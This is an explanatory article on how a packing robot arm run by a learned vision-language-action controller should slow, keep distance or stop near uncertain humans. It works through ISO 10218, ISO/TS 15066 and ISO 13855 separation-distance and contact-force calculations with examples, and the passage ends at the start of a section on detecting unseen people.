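# How a learned robot controller should yield when uncertain about nearby humans

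## What yielding means for a robot with a learned controller

A robot yields when it gives up speed, space or its task in favour of a person who is or may be near. For most of their history, industrial robots rarely had to yield, because factories fenced them off and kept people out while they moved. The first, the Unimate, started work in a General Motors die-casting plant in the early 1960s and followed stored step-by-step commands, according to *ISO 10218-1:2025*, an article from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). Many robots now work without a fence, and a growing number run on controllers that engineers trained on data instead of writing by hand. A learned controller must still make the robot yield when it is unclear whether a person is near, where that person will move next, or what they want.

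A robot arm might pack boxes beside a tall shelf in a warehouse, using a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction ("put the four cartons in the box and fold the flaps") into motions. A worker may step out from behind the shelf, where they were hidden from every camera, or a worker already in plain view may reach into the box while the gripper is descending. The arm should yield in both cases, though for different reasons and probably in different ways.

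### What counts as yielding

A robot arm yields when it slows down, keeps a wider gap than geometry requires, or breaks off its task because a nearby person might move. Steering around a pallet is not yielding, because the pallet will stay where it is and the arm can pass a few centimetres away at full speed. A wide detour around a worker is both steering and yielding if the arm leaves the extra margin because the worker might move.

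In an emergency stop, a person notices the danger and presses a button. The robot needs no sensor for people, and it stays still until someone resets it. Yielding, by contrast, starts from the robot's own measurements and can end without anyone's help. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a Google model that halts a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and resumes work only once the area is clear. A robot that yields well still needs an emergency stop button. According to Tech Briefs (2025), Melonee Wise of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics complained in a talk at a 2025 trade show that the humanoid industry lacked even that button.

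Lowering the arm's speed so that a touch would stay harmless is yielding. Soft mechanical design (padding, rounded edges, light links, springs in the joints) also makes a collision hurt less, but it isn't yielding, because it is always in effect and no measurement triggers it.

In the same talk, Wise pointed out that wheeled warehouse robots stay safe mainly by keeping their distance and stopping when someone comes too close, but a robot with hands is there to touch things. A packing arm therefore cannot stay safe by keeping clear of everything. Wise uses "cooperative" safety for cases where a person and a robot share a space but not objects, and "collaborative" safety for cases where they may touch the same object at the same time. By these definitions, the worker who comes round the shelf needs cooperative safety, and the worker with a hand in the box needs collaborative safety. In 2025,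 Wise counted no humanoid robots that were cooperatively safe.

### What the robot can be uncertain about

A camera image with no people in it doesn't rule out someone behind the shelf, because it shows only what is in the camera's line of sight. A second camera on the far side of the shelf would remove most of the doubt. Without one, the arm has to move as if someone were about to appear.

Even when a worker is in view, their next movement is uncertain. But a person can cover only a limited distance in half a second, so an engineer can bound the area the worker could reach without predicting where they will go.

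The worker's intent has no such boundary. A worker reaching into the box may be removing a damaged carton, in which case the arm should stop filling that box, or straightening a flap, in which case a short pause is enough. A limit on hand speed can't distinguish these cases. The robot might be able to distinguish them from the camera image or the worker's earlier actions, or by asking the worker.

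A robot may be unsure whether a person is present, how they will move next, or what they intend to do, and these uncertainties can occur separately. When a worker stands still with a palm on the rim of the box, the robot can be sure the worker is there and fairly sure where they will be in a tenth of a second, but not what they intend to do. Someone walking down the aisle past the shelf has an obvious purpose but may still be out of sight. If the controller treated all of this as one quantity and stopped the arm whenever it was high, the arm would pack very few boxes, because the shelf always blocks part of the robot's view. The designer therefore needs to decide how much speed, space or work the robot should give up for each kind of uncertainty.

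### What a learned policy is

A policy is the rule that maps what a robot measures to what it does next. A learned policy is one produced by training, usually a neural network. In reinforcement learning, engineers define a reward, such as one point for each carton in the box, and an algorithm tries actions, mostly in simulation, and adjusts the network to increase the total reward. In imitation learning, people demonstrate the task, often by steering the robot remotely, and the algorithm adjusts the network until it reproduces their motions.

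The packing arm runs on a vision-language-action model, or VLA: a large learned policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot motions. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, traces the boom in such models to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2, a language model that it had trained on images as well as text and then taught to generate robot actions directly. The survey by Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, sets out the build that most VLAs now share. A visual encoder turns the images into numerical features, a language model combines these with the instruction, and an action decoder turns the result into commands for the motors. In symbols the policy is

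$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, l),$$

the probability of taking action $a_t$ at time $t$, given the observations $o$ up to that time and the instruction $l$. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. Most VLAs learn by imitation, and their training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, l)\right],$$

where the average runs over recorded demonstrations of length $T$. The loss is small when the network gives high probability to whatever the demonstrator did.

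The formula has no term for people. A policy trained only this way yields to a worker only as much as the demonstrators did in similar scenes. If nobody stepped out from behind a shelf during the recordings, training has never corrected the policy's response to that event, and the robot may stop or keep packing. Reinforcement learning has the same gap when the reward counts only cartons.

Reading a VLA's code will not reveal whether the policy stops for people. In a hand-written controller, an inspector can look for the line that stops the arm when a scanner detects somebody within a metre. A VLA's code mostly describes how to multiply large arrays of numbers, and it is the same whether or not the policy stops. That behaviour depends on the parameters, and OpenVLA, an open model that Li and colleagues discuss, has seven billion of them. Engineers therefore have to run the policy to learn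 how it behaves near people, and each run covers only the situation that somebody thought to set up.

Many VLAs make this worse by outputting an "action chunk", a sequence of future actions from a single observation, which makes motion smoother and lets the model run less often. If a chunk covers one second and the robot executes all of it, a worker who comes round the shelf just after the camera frame can walk more than a metre before the policy receives an image with a person in it.

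*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) found that no model kept its rate of broken safety constraints below 30% when it had to reason jointly about the robot's physical limits, physics and visual cues. The figure is out of date, since the models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, and the test measured reasoning about scenes rather than control of an arm. Hansen and Xu report that Google's later Gemini Robotics ER 2 detects nearby people better than its predecessor and other leading models. A second result from the 2025 paper will probably last longer. Smaller, faster models, the kind that can run on the robot itself, generally scored lower than large ones. Every model improved when it could use more computation before answering, but an arm with a worker's hand in front of it has little time for that.

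### Where learned policies now work near people

Constantin (2026) reported in July, in *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots*, that the warehouse robotics company Nomagic runs a VLA in live warehouses, a setting close to that of the packing arm beside the shelf. Nomagic credits the VLA with halving the human interventions its robots cause.

In the autumn, Google DeepMind, the robot maker Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz put Apollo 2 humanoids on car production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. A VLA controlled the robots' arms and hands as they sorted metal brackets into containers. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes the project as a proof of concept. The lines were operating at the time, according to Monitor's *Googlova umetna inteligenca v Mercedesovih tovarnah razvršča avtomobilske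 dele* (2026), a Slovenian magazine report, but Google has not disclosed how long the trial ran or how often people had to help. The 96% is a success rate for handling brackets and does not measure how the robots behaved when a worker came close.

Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the logistics company GXO plans to test Apollo robots in picking and packing alongside its staff from 2027. If the trials succeed, GXO plans to deploy up to 1,000 of them over four years.

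### The layers that can make the arm yield

Between the camera and the motors, a robot of this kind usually has three layers of control.

The top layer consists of the policy and, often, a model above it that plans the job. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes such a pair at Google. A reasoning model processes video of the room, splits the job into steps and hands each step to the policy, a vision-language-action model (VLA). The reasoning model can also bring the robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close, and Google tests whether it asks for human help when it is uncertain. Only the policy layer can yield because of what a person wants. If the hand in the box is taking a carton out, the lower layers will not detect this.

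Engineers can add a safety filter below the policy, which checks each action the policy proposes and passes, alters or replaces it. The filter uses estimates of where people are and a model of how the arm moves and brakes. It can yield because the next motion would leave too little room to stop if the worker stepped forward, regardless of why the worker might do so.

The lowest layer consists of safety-rated stop functions, meaning that engineers have designed and assessed them to keep their rate of dangerous failure below a limit in a functional safety standard. They use their own sensors, such as a laser scanner near the floor or a light curtain across an opening, and can stop the robot whatever the policy is doing. They respond to coarse conditions, such as something entering a zone, the arm moving too fast, too much contact force or a sensor failure. A simple scanner can't distinguish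 a worker from a trolley, but it will stop the arm even when the VLA's output is nonsense, because it takes no input from the VLA.

The robot still needs the lowest layer even though the policy layer can detect people and stop. In *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, Google DeepMind compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, none of them a perfect barrier, and says its models' ability to stop when people enter the work area is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A model that stops the robot in nearly every test may still fail far more often than a functional safety standard allows, and engineers cannot derive its failure rate from its design, as they can for a scanner and a relay.

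The lower layers also depend on the policy. If the arm lowers cartons onto the worker's hand within every speed and force limit, the scanner and the filter won't intervene, even though the arm is in the way and the worker wanted it to wait. Only the policy can correct this. A policy that slows the arm early also reduces how often the lower layers have to stop it abruptly, which matters for throughput and for how long workers tolerate the machine.

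### The standards behind the lowest layer

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, whose second edition dates from 2011. In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) added a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, which gave distance and contact limits for robots that share a space with people. A new edition of ISO 10218, published in February 2025 after nearly eight years of work, incorporated the specification's content, as The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) describes. The new edition uses the term "collaborative applications" instead of "collaborative robots" because an arm that is harmless when holding a carton can be dangerous when holding a knife. Engineers therefore assess the arm together with its tool, load, surroundings and task.

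The standard requires safety to be assessed for the particular application, which is hard to reconcile with VLAs. The newsletter essay *The Qualification Doesn't Transfer* contrasts this requirement with Gemini Robotics 2, where a single trained model drives three different combinations of body and hands. The objection seems right, though limited. A safety case for the packing arm covers one gripper, one shelf and one set of boxes, and the VLA's ability to work with another gripper after a little extra training does not extend it.

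The standard also does not cover many of the settings where learned policies are starting to be used. According to ISO (2025), Part 2 excludes consumer products and service robots to which the public has access, as well as the hazards of mobility when an arm is mounted on a mobile platform. It therefore covers an arm fixed to a warehouse floor but only partly covers a humanoid that walks between shelves. A separate standard for robots that must actively keep their balance, ISO 25785-1, was still in development in 2025. Part 2 does not apply to homes at all, although robots with learned policies are already being tested there. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robot maker Figure tried its humanoids in 30 unfamiliar homes, where they completed 56% of the household trials.

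## The distance and contact limits set by ISO/TS 15066

ISO/TS 15066 gives two main ways to protect a worker near a moving arm. Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops early enough to be at rest before a person can reach it. Under power and force limiting, the robot may touch a person, but it keeps the force, pressure or energy of the contact below a limit for each part of the body. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) expresses both rules as a cap on the robot's speed. Such a cap works the same way whether the controller is hand-written or learned.

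### Adding up the separation distance

The protective separation distance is the smallest gap that the specification permits, at a given moment, between a person and a hazardous moving part of the robot. Once the gap shrinks to this distance, the robot has to start stopping. The distance must therefore cover everything that could close the gap before the arm is still, plus an allowance for errors in the measurements. Fraunhofer's *User Manual* (2021), the guide to a planning tool from the German research organisation, lists six contributions. For a worker who walks at a constant speed, and an arm that holds its speed until the brakes engage, they add up to

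$$S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z_d + Z_r.$$

Suppose the packing arm beside the shelf is moving at $v_r = 1.0$ m/s towards a worker who is walking towards it. The worker's speed $v_h$ is usually taken as 1.6 m/s, the walking speed in ISO 13855, the standard on where to place safeguards such as light curtains. The reaction time $T_r$ runs from when the sensor detects that the gap is too small until the brakes engage. The stopping time $T_s$ runs from then until every joint is at rest. If $T_r$ is 0.1 s and $T_s$ is 0.3 s, the worker can walk 0.64 m in those 0.4 s, which is more than half of the final distance.

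The arm also travels $v_r T_r = 0.10$ m before the brakes engage. If it then brakes evenly, its average speed while braking is half of 1.0 m/s, so the braking distance $B$ is 0.15 m.

The intrusion distance $C$ allows for the part of a body that gets past the edge of the monitored area before the sensor responds. Fingers, for example, can pass between the parallel beams of a light curtain. For such a curtain, *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives the ISO 13855 rule $C = 8(d - 14)$, in millimetres, where $d$ is the size of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. The packing arm's $C$ of 0.20 m corresponds to a curtain that detects anything at least 39 mm across.

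The last two terms are $Z_d$, the error in the sensor's estimate of where the worker is, and $Z_r$, the error in the robot's estimate of where its own parts are. For the packing arm they total 0.06 m. The table compares the full-speed case with a slow arm (0.25 m/s, stopping in 0.1 s) and with a full-speed arm that takes 0.2 s longer to react.

| Contribution (m) | Full speed | Slow arm | Full speed, 0.2 s more delay |
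|---|---|---|---|
| Worker's walk | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| Arm's travel before braking | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Arm's travel while braking | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Intrusion distance | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Position errors | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| **Protective separation distance** | **1.15** | **0.62** | **1.67** |

Uncertainty about the worker or the robot adds distance to this sum. A tracking system that is 10 cm less accurate needs a gap 10 cm wider. At full speed the worker and the arm approach each other at 2.6 m/s, so 0.2 s of extra delay adds 0.52 m. The formula has no term for how likely the worker is to approach. It adds the same 0.64 m for someone standing with their back to the arm as for someone walking towards it, unless the engineer replaces the assumed 1.6 m/s with a measured speed. That requires a sensor certified for the purpose, and such sensors have only recently come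 onto the market.

The extra distance that delay requires is a good reason to give the stop function its own sensors. If the arm relied on its VLA to detect the worker and executed every one-second action chunk in full, the reaction time could grow by a second. The required distance would then rise by 2.6 m, to 3.75 m, and few packing stations have that much free floor around them. *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* (Marvel and Norcross, 2016), an analysis and test of the equation published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also assigns the monitoring to external observer systems built into the robot's work area.

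### Turning the distance into a speed limit

In operation, the safety controller measures the gap and has to work out how fast the arm may move. Solving the formula for the robot's speed gives the classical limit that Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, use as their baseline:

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{v_h^2 + (a_s T_r)^2 + 2a_s(d_0 - C)} - a_s T_r - v_h.$$

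Here $d_0$ is the measured gap, $a_s$ is the arm's braking deceleration, and $C$ now stands for all the fixed allowances, which total 0.26 m for the packing arm. An arm that stops from 1.0 m/s in 0.3 s brakes at about 3.3 m/s². It may move at its full 1.0 m/s when the gap is 1.15 m, but only at 0.57 m/s when the gap is 0.80 m and 0.29 m/s when it is 0.60 m. The slow arm in the table needs slightly more room because its 0.1 s stop is gentler than 3.3 m/s². The speed cap reaches zero at 0.42 m, because the worker could walk 0.16 m during the reaction time and the fixed allowances take up the other 0.26 m.

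Many factory cells use a cruder version of the formula. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells where a horizontal laser scanner watches a protective field near the robot and a warning field around it. The robot runs at normal speed while the warning field is empty. Once somebody enters that field, the robot slows linearly as they approach, and stops when they reach the edge of the protective field. An engineer can set this up with two distances and no square root, but the linear speed limit has to stay below the formula's curve, so the robot often moves more slowly than the formula would allow.

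The amount of work lost to these limits varies widely. Parma and colleagues simulated a pick-and-place job for 15,000 s against recordings of a moving person. With the classical limit, the arm averaged 15% of its planned speed and completed 41 laps. With a filter that could also steer the arm aside, it completed 994 laps but strayed far from its planned path. Parma and colleagues attribute the classical limit's slowness to two assumptions: that the person keeps walking at a constant speed, and that the gap is smallest only after the robot has fully stopped. A person who has already begun to slow down or turn away will usually leave more room than the limit assumes.

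*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) reports a much smaller loss from a factory robot with learned control. Its safety system surrounds each link of the arm with a sphere, recalculates the radius from the ISO/TS 15066 formula every 0.1 s, and stops the robot if a person enters a sphere. The spheres grow as the robot speeds up. Total production time was 11% longer than without any safety stops. A sphere has the same radius in every direction, which suits a learned policy because nobody can predict which way the arm will turn next.

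The two results are compatible. The simulated arm worked close to a person who kept coming back, and its baseline controller could slow down along the planned path but not leave it. How often people come near probably affects productivity more than the choice of formula does.

### Running, reaching and heavier loads

The calculation protects the worker only if its bounds on human speed, measurement error, and the robot's stopping time all hold.

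A worker who jogs around the shelf at 3 m/s exceeds the walking speed that the standard assumes. If the arm starts to stop at a gap of 1.15 m, the worker will meet the gripper after about 0.3 s, while the gripper is still moving at about 0.3 m/s. This assumes that the measured gap is exact and the worker's arms stay at their sides, so the collision happens even with every allowance in the sum available as extra distance. Covering jogging would require a gap of 1.71 m. Most sites instead rely on rules against running, and the standard's choice of a walking speed depends on people following them.

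People do not always keep clear of the monitored area. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), guidance from the German association for statutory accident insurance, draws on tests in which people worked beside a simulated robot in virtual reality. Cautious participants kept extra distance from the edge of the monitored area, while others took the shortest route and accepted that they would sometimes trigger a stop. Triggering a stop is harmless as long as the distance is right, but it reduces production, and DGUV warns that frequent unwanted stops tempt people to bypass the system.

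ISO 13855 sets a speed of 2.0 m/s for hands, compared with 1.6 m/s for a walking person. Using the hand speed increases the packing arm's separation distance by 0.16 m to 1.31 m. *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from the safety equipment maker Pilz, explains that engineers may go back to 1.6 m/s when the calculated distance exceeds 0.5 m, provided the final distance is at least 0.5 m. The lower speed is sensible for someone who has to walk up to the machine, but less so for a worker who already stands beside the box and only has to reach.

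The larger problem with a lunge is that a sensor may locate a worker's torso to within 5 cm and still miss the hand stretched out in front of it. DGUV gives required distances for a sensor above a robot, with a total response time of 0.3 s and a position error of 50 mm. If the sensor detects objects 55 mm across, it can detect an upper arm, so only the forearm and hand can get past it, and the required distance is 0.97 m. At 70 mm it can no longer detect an arm reliably, so the engineer must allow 0.85 m for a whole outstretched arm, and the distance rises to 1.45 m. A still coarser sensor, at 200 mm, adds only another 0.13 m. For the packing arm, raising $C$ from 0.20 m to 0.85 m would lengthen the distance from 1.15 m to 1.80 m.

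A heavier load can make the arm take longer to stop than the assumed bound. If a full carton increases braking time from 0.3 s to 0.5 s, the worker can walk 0.32 m further and the arm travels another 0.10 m, so the required separation becomes 1.57 m. Fraunhofer notes that braking time and distance depend heavily on speed, load and how far the arm is extended, and that manufacturers usually publish them for 33%, 66% and 100% of each maximum. Many publish them only for the first three or four joints. An engineer can look up the values for a fixed program's motion, but a VLA may pick up a carton that nobody weighed and carry it with the arm fully extended. The safe choice is therefore to use the worst published value, which also means keeping a larger gap whenever the arm moves without a load.

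Stopping performance also changes as the robot ages. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) works through a case where the reaction time rises by 60 ms, braking weakens to 1.2 m/s² and the allowance for sensor error grows by 0.10 m. The required distance rises by 0.956 m, to about 2.86 m. Weaker braking adds 0.70 m of that, the slower reaction 0.156 m and the sensor allowance the remaining 0.10 m. A person 2.0 m away, who was far enough away under the original calculation, is now 0.86 m too close. Wear, heat, a slippery floor or a dirty lens can each change one of these values, so a distance calculated at installation can become wrong without any change to the software.

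A fixed stopping time is harder to justify for humanoid robots. According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, the time a humanoid takes to stop depends on its balancing policy, which nobody has certified, and on where it is in its stride. The robot may also walk towards the light curtain while a person approaches from the other side. The 2026 paper therefore uses the longest stop measured in its experiments, restricts where and how fast the robot may walk, and presents the resulting distance as a rationale for the curtain's placement, not as a certified separation. That seems the most anyone can claim when a learned policy controls the stop. The packing arm's brakes work without the VLA, so engineers can still measure $T_s$ directly.

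### What changed in ISO 13855 and ISO 10218

ISO 13855 began as a standard for machines that stay in one place, which left robot engineers to adapt it to a hazard that moves. The 2024 edition covers moving hazards directly. As Pilz summarises it, the distance for a person whose direction of approach is unknown is now

$$S = K T + D_{DS} + S_M + Z.$$

$K$ is the person's approach speed and $T$ is the total response time of the system. $D_{DS}$ replaces the old intrusion distance and is the furthest a person could reach over, through or under the monitored area. $S_M$ is the distance the hazard moves. For a machine that holds a steady speed $v_0$ and then brakes for a time $t_m$ at a deceleration $d$, $S_M$ equals $v_0 T - \tfrac{1}{2} d\, t_m^2$. The packing arm's values give 0.25 m, the sum of the 0.10 m and 0.15 m in the table. The edition also adds an allowance for a machine that is still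 speeding up when the stop signal arrives. A learned policy can command acceleration at any moment, so its engineers can't justify omitting this allowance by pointing to a fixed program.

$Z$ covers the errors that the 2010 edition did not list. According to DGUV, these are uncertainty in the positions of the person and the machine, false readings from nearby reflectors, brakes that weaken, and too little ground clearance under a moving vehicle. The walking speed is still 1.6 m/s. Pilz adds that when engineers measure the response time instead of calculating it, they must use the highest of ten measurements. The new edition also lowers the gap under a sensor's monitored area from 300 mm to 200 mm where the sensor is used only to detect a whole person entering, unless a risk assessment shows that nobody could crawl beneath the area.

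ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), the current ISO 10218-2, still cites the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, which lacks these changes. Only the cited edition of a dated reference applies, so a builder who follows ISO 10218-2 doesn't have to use the 2024 formula. In many cells the result would hardly differ, because ISO 10218-2 has its own distance calculation, which already covers the robot's movement. But an engineer who works from the older list of errors could overlook weakening brakes or a reflector, and using the newer list takes little extra work.

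ISO 10218-2 has since made the distance rule binding. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the old and new texts clause by clause in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* and found that the formulas of ISO/TS 15066 are now in Annex L, a mandatory part of the standard, while clause 5.14.5 sets out the requirements for speed and separation monitoring. The new text also links the method more closely to the reliability of the electronics that carry it out, and requires the builder to tell the user the stopping distances and how many people the system allows for. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by a member of the responsible committees, reports that the European Union listed both parts of ISO 10218 as harmonised standards on 7 September 2026. A manufacturer who follows them can now presume that the machine meets the corresponding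 requirements of EU machinery law.

### How much contact is acceptable

A worker with a hand in the box is less than 0.42 m from the gripper. Speed and separation monitoring would hold the packing arm still until the worker removed the hand, even if the worker only wanted to straighten a flap while the arm kept working at the other end. Power and force limiting lets the arm keep moving if a collision would stay below the contact limits for the body.

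How a collision affects a person depends on how long it lasts and whether they can move away. If the gripper knocks a forearm aside, the force peaks and falls within a fraction of a second. If it presses a hand against the rim of the box, the force peaks and then the squeeze continues until the robot arm backs off. ISO 10218-2 calls the knock a transient contact and the squeeze a quasi-static contact. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) separates duration from clamping more carefully. It treats every contact as having a transient phase, lasting about half a second, in which the robot must limit the peak force. A quasi-static phase follows, in which a steady force must stay below the level where pain begins. Both phases matter for a clamped hand, but the quasi-static phase hardly matters for a body part that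 is free to move.

Annex M of ISO 10218-2 lists limits for 29 places on the body. Hartmann and colleagues found these limits unchanged from ISO/TS 15066. The annex is only informative, but the mandatory text refers to it, so builders have little reason to use anything else. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces a shorter table that models each body region as a mass on a spring, which an engineer can use to convert a force limit into a speed limit.

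The calculation treats the collision as two masses, the robot's $m_R$ and the body region's $m_H$, with a spring of stiffness $k$ between them. The spring compresses until robot and body move at the same speed. At that point the energy of their relative motion, $\tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2$, has all gone into the spring, which holds $F^2/2k$. The reduced mass $\mu$ combines the two masses:

$$\mu = \left(\frac{1}{m_H} + \frac{1}{m_R}\right)^{-1}.$$

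Setting the two energies equal, with $F$ at its limit $F_{\max}$, gives the highest permissible speed:

$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}.$$

For the robot's mass, ISO/TS 15066 takes half the mass of all the moving parts plus the whole load. Suppose the packing arm's moving parts weigh 20 kg and the gripper and carton another 2 kg, so that $m_R$ is 12 kg. For the chest, the table gives a force limit of 140 N, a stiffness of 25 N/mm and a mass of 40 kg. The reduced mass is then 9.2 kg, and

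$$v_{\max} = \frac{140}{\sqrt{9.2 \times 25\,000}} \approx 0.29 \text{ m/s}.$$

The same arm would push on the chest with about 480 N at its full speed of 1.0 m/s. The speed cap is proportional to the force limit, so it doubles to 0.58 m/s wherever the specification allows twice the force for a brief push.

Other parts of the body give very different caps for the same 12 kg:

| Body region | Force limit (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Mass (kg) | Speed cap (m/s) |
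|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | 75 | 4.4 | 0.13 |
| Chest | 140 | 25 | 40 | 0.29 |
| Lower arm and wrist | 160 | 40 | 2 | 0.61 |
| Hand and fingers | 140 | 75 | 0.6 | 0.68 |

The hand has the highest speed cap because it is light and the robot arm can push it out of the way. If the rim of the box holds the hand in place, the reduced mass rises from 0.57 kg to the arm's full 12 kg, and the cap drops from 0.68 m/s to 0.15 m/s. A VLA may therefore lower a carton more than four times as fast beside the worker's fingers as onto them, but a safety layer that can't tell the two motions apart has to use 0.15 m/s for both.

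The formula limits the relative speed of the two bodies, but the robot controls only its own motion. A hand moving towards the gripper at 0.4 m/s uses up more than half of the 0.68 m/s limit.

### Objections to the simple contact model

Counting half the robot's mass is easy, but the mass that a person feels in a collision depends on the arm's posture and on the direction of the push. Engineers can calculate this "reflected mass" from

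$$\frac{1}{m_R} = u^{T} J\, M^{-1} J^{T} u,$$

where $u$ is the direction of the collision, $J$ is the matrix that converts joint speeds into tool speed, and $M$ is the arm's inertia matrix. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi regard the half-mass rule as conservative, meaning that it usually overstates the mass and slows the robot more than necessary. Thumm and colleagues cite experiments by Kirschner and colleagues that show the rule to be incorrect, and they recommend the reflected mass instead.

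Either judgement can be right, depending on the arm's posture. A bent arm that swings sideways often has a reflected mass well below half its weight. When the arm is almost straight, its joints can barely move the tool along the arm's length, so the right-hand side of the equation approaches zero and the reflected mass in that direction becomes very large. The tool also moves slowly in that direction, which limits the damage. But a rule that ignores posture is not guaranteed to err on the safe side, and a learned policy may choose postures that no engineer would have programmed.

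Calculating the reflected mass requires knowing the direction of the collision. According to Thumm and colleagues, Haddadin and colleagues combined the reflected mass with a database of injuries to find the highest safe speed, but their method assumed that the point and direction of contact were known and that the person stood still. Later work averaged the mass over all possible directions, so the direction no longer had to be known, but this average cannot guarantee safety because the actual collision may come from a worse direction. Other methods cap the robot's total kinetic energy. This limit holds for any direction, but it slows the robot down because it must assume that the robot will hit the most vulnerable body part.

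Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi try to reduce the mass itself. Their controller drives the motors so that the arm responds to a push as a lighter arm would, and the formula then allows a higher speed. They tested it in simulation on a three-joint arm and a Franka Emika Panda. The method is probably weakest in the first few milliseconds of a real impact. Thumm and colleagues report that robots that stop after detecting a collision react too slowly to reduce the initial peak in force, and a controller that must measure a push before yielding may have the same delay.

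The 0.25 m/s speed limit has also drawn criticism. ISO 10218-2 requires a reduced-speed function capped at this speed, and Thumm and colleagues read the final draft of the standard as treating any contact below it as safe. But by the formula above, an arm with an effective mass of more than about 18 kg exerts more than 140 N on the chest at 0.25 m/s, and even the 12 kg packing arm exceeds the limits for a face or a clamped hand. The published standard partly addresses this problem. Hartmann and colleagues point out that it now requires builders who rely on force limiting to measure forces and pressures in actual contacts, so a low speed alone will not get such an application approved.

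The most serious objection is that a force limit does not account for sharp edges. A force of 140 N spread over 10 cm² of padding exerts a pressure of 14 N/cm², but the same force on 1 cm² at the corner of a gripper finger exerts ten times that pressure. The standard therefore sets separate pressure limits, which IBF Solutions notes matter most for sharp-edged tools and workpieces. Even so, in tests by Kirschner and colleagues on tissue outside the body, clamping with an edged object damaged skin at levels within the ISO limits. In a follow-up study without clamping, critical skin injuries occurred only at impact speeds 5 to 20 times higher.

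The follow-up study also suggests that a safety system can allow a far higher speed if it can establish that a collision could not clamp anyone. It then needs the strict limits only where the arm might trap somebody against a table or a shelf. Thumm and colleagues' SARA shield, a safety filter, does this by calculating everywhere the person and the robot could be during the next moments and sorting the possible contacts by type. Its energy limits depend on the geometry of the robot link, so a sharp edge gets a lower limit than a rounded one. For the packing arm, rounded gripper fingers and a box with soft flaps would be a simpler measure and would already help a good deal.

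The limits may change. Thumm and colleagues found that experiments broadly confirm the ISO values for clamping with blunt objects, though results vary widely between studies. A note in ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016), states that its contact values "are expected to evolve in future editions", and ISO has listed the specification for revision since June 2025. *Collaborative Safety*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, describes the planned successor, ISO 15066-1, as a standard on biomechanical thresholds and data. A wider ISO report on contact limits for all kinds of machinery went back to its committee in February 2026.

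### When to yield by distance and when by contact energy

Separation monitoring lets the packing arm work at full speed with any tool, including a blade, but it requires enough free floor space and a sensor that detects every person in time. The arm can stay within contact limits even when a worker goes undetected, provided it always moves slowly enough for the most vulnerable body part it might hit. Many shared workplaces operate this way. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* describes the usual practice as a constant speed chosen for the worst possible collision, which lengthens every work cycle even when the room is empty.

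A robot that a builder has assessed for both rules can switch between them, since satisfying either one protects the worker. The packing arm may move at 1.0 m/s when the nearest person is at least 1.15 m away. As the worker approaches, the separation rule lowers the speed cap, which reaches 0.29 m/s at 0.60 m, the same as the contact limit for the chest. Closer than that, the arm can follow the contact limit and keep moving at 0.29 m/s, whereas the separation rule would require it to stop at 0.42 m. If the arm only has to be slow at contact, not stopped, it can also brake later, so at full speed it needs a gap of about 1.00 m instead of 1.15 m.

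These figures assume the chest is the part at risk. For a hand against the rim of the box, the contact cap is 0.15 m/s, and the two rules give the same speed limit at a gap of about 0.51 m. If the sensors can't rule out that the worker will lean in face first, the cap is 0.13 m/s or lower, and the builder has to assess contact with the head separately. Knowing which part of the body is near, and whether the arm could trap it, therefore lets the arm move significantly faster at close range. Further away, it makes little difference, because the arm will have stopped or nearly stopped before any part of the worker reaches it.

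The packing arm should yield by distance when the worker steps out from behind the shelf, because it is moving fast but still has room to stop, and a collision at 1.0 m/s would exceed the chest limit by more than a factor of three. When the worker has a hand in the box, the arm should yield by contact energy if the gripper is blunt and the arm can stay below 0.15 m/s near the rim. If the gripper holds a box cutter, the arm should stand still until the hand is out.

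## Uncertainty about whether a person is there

The separation distance protects only workers the sensors have detected. For most of the day the packing arm's cameras will detect nobody, and the controller has to estimate how likely it is that they have missed someone.

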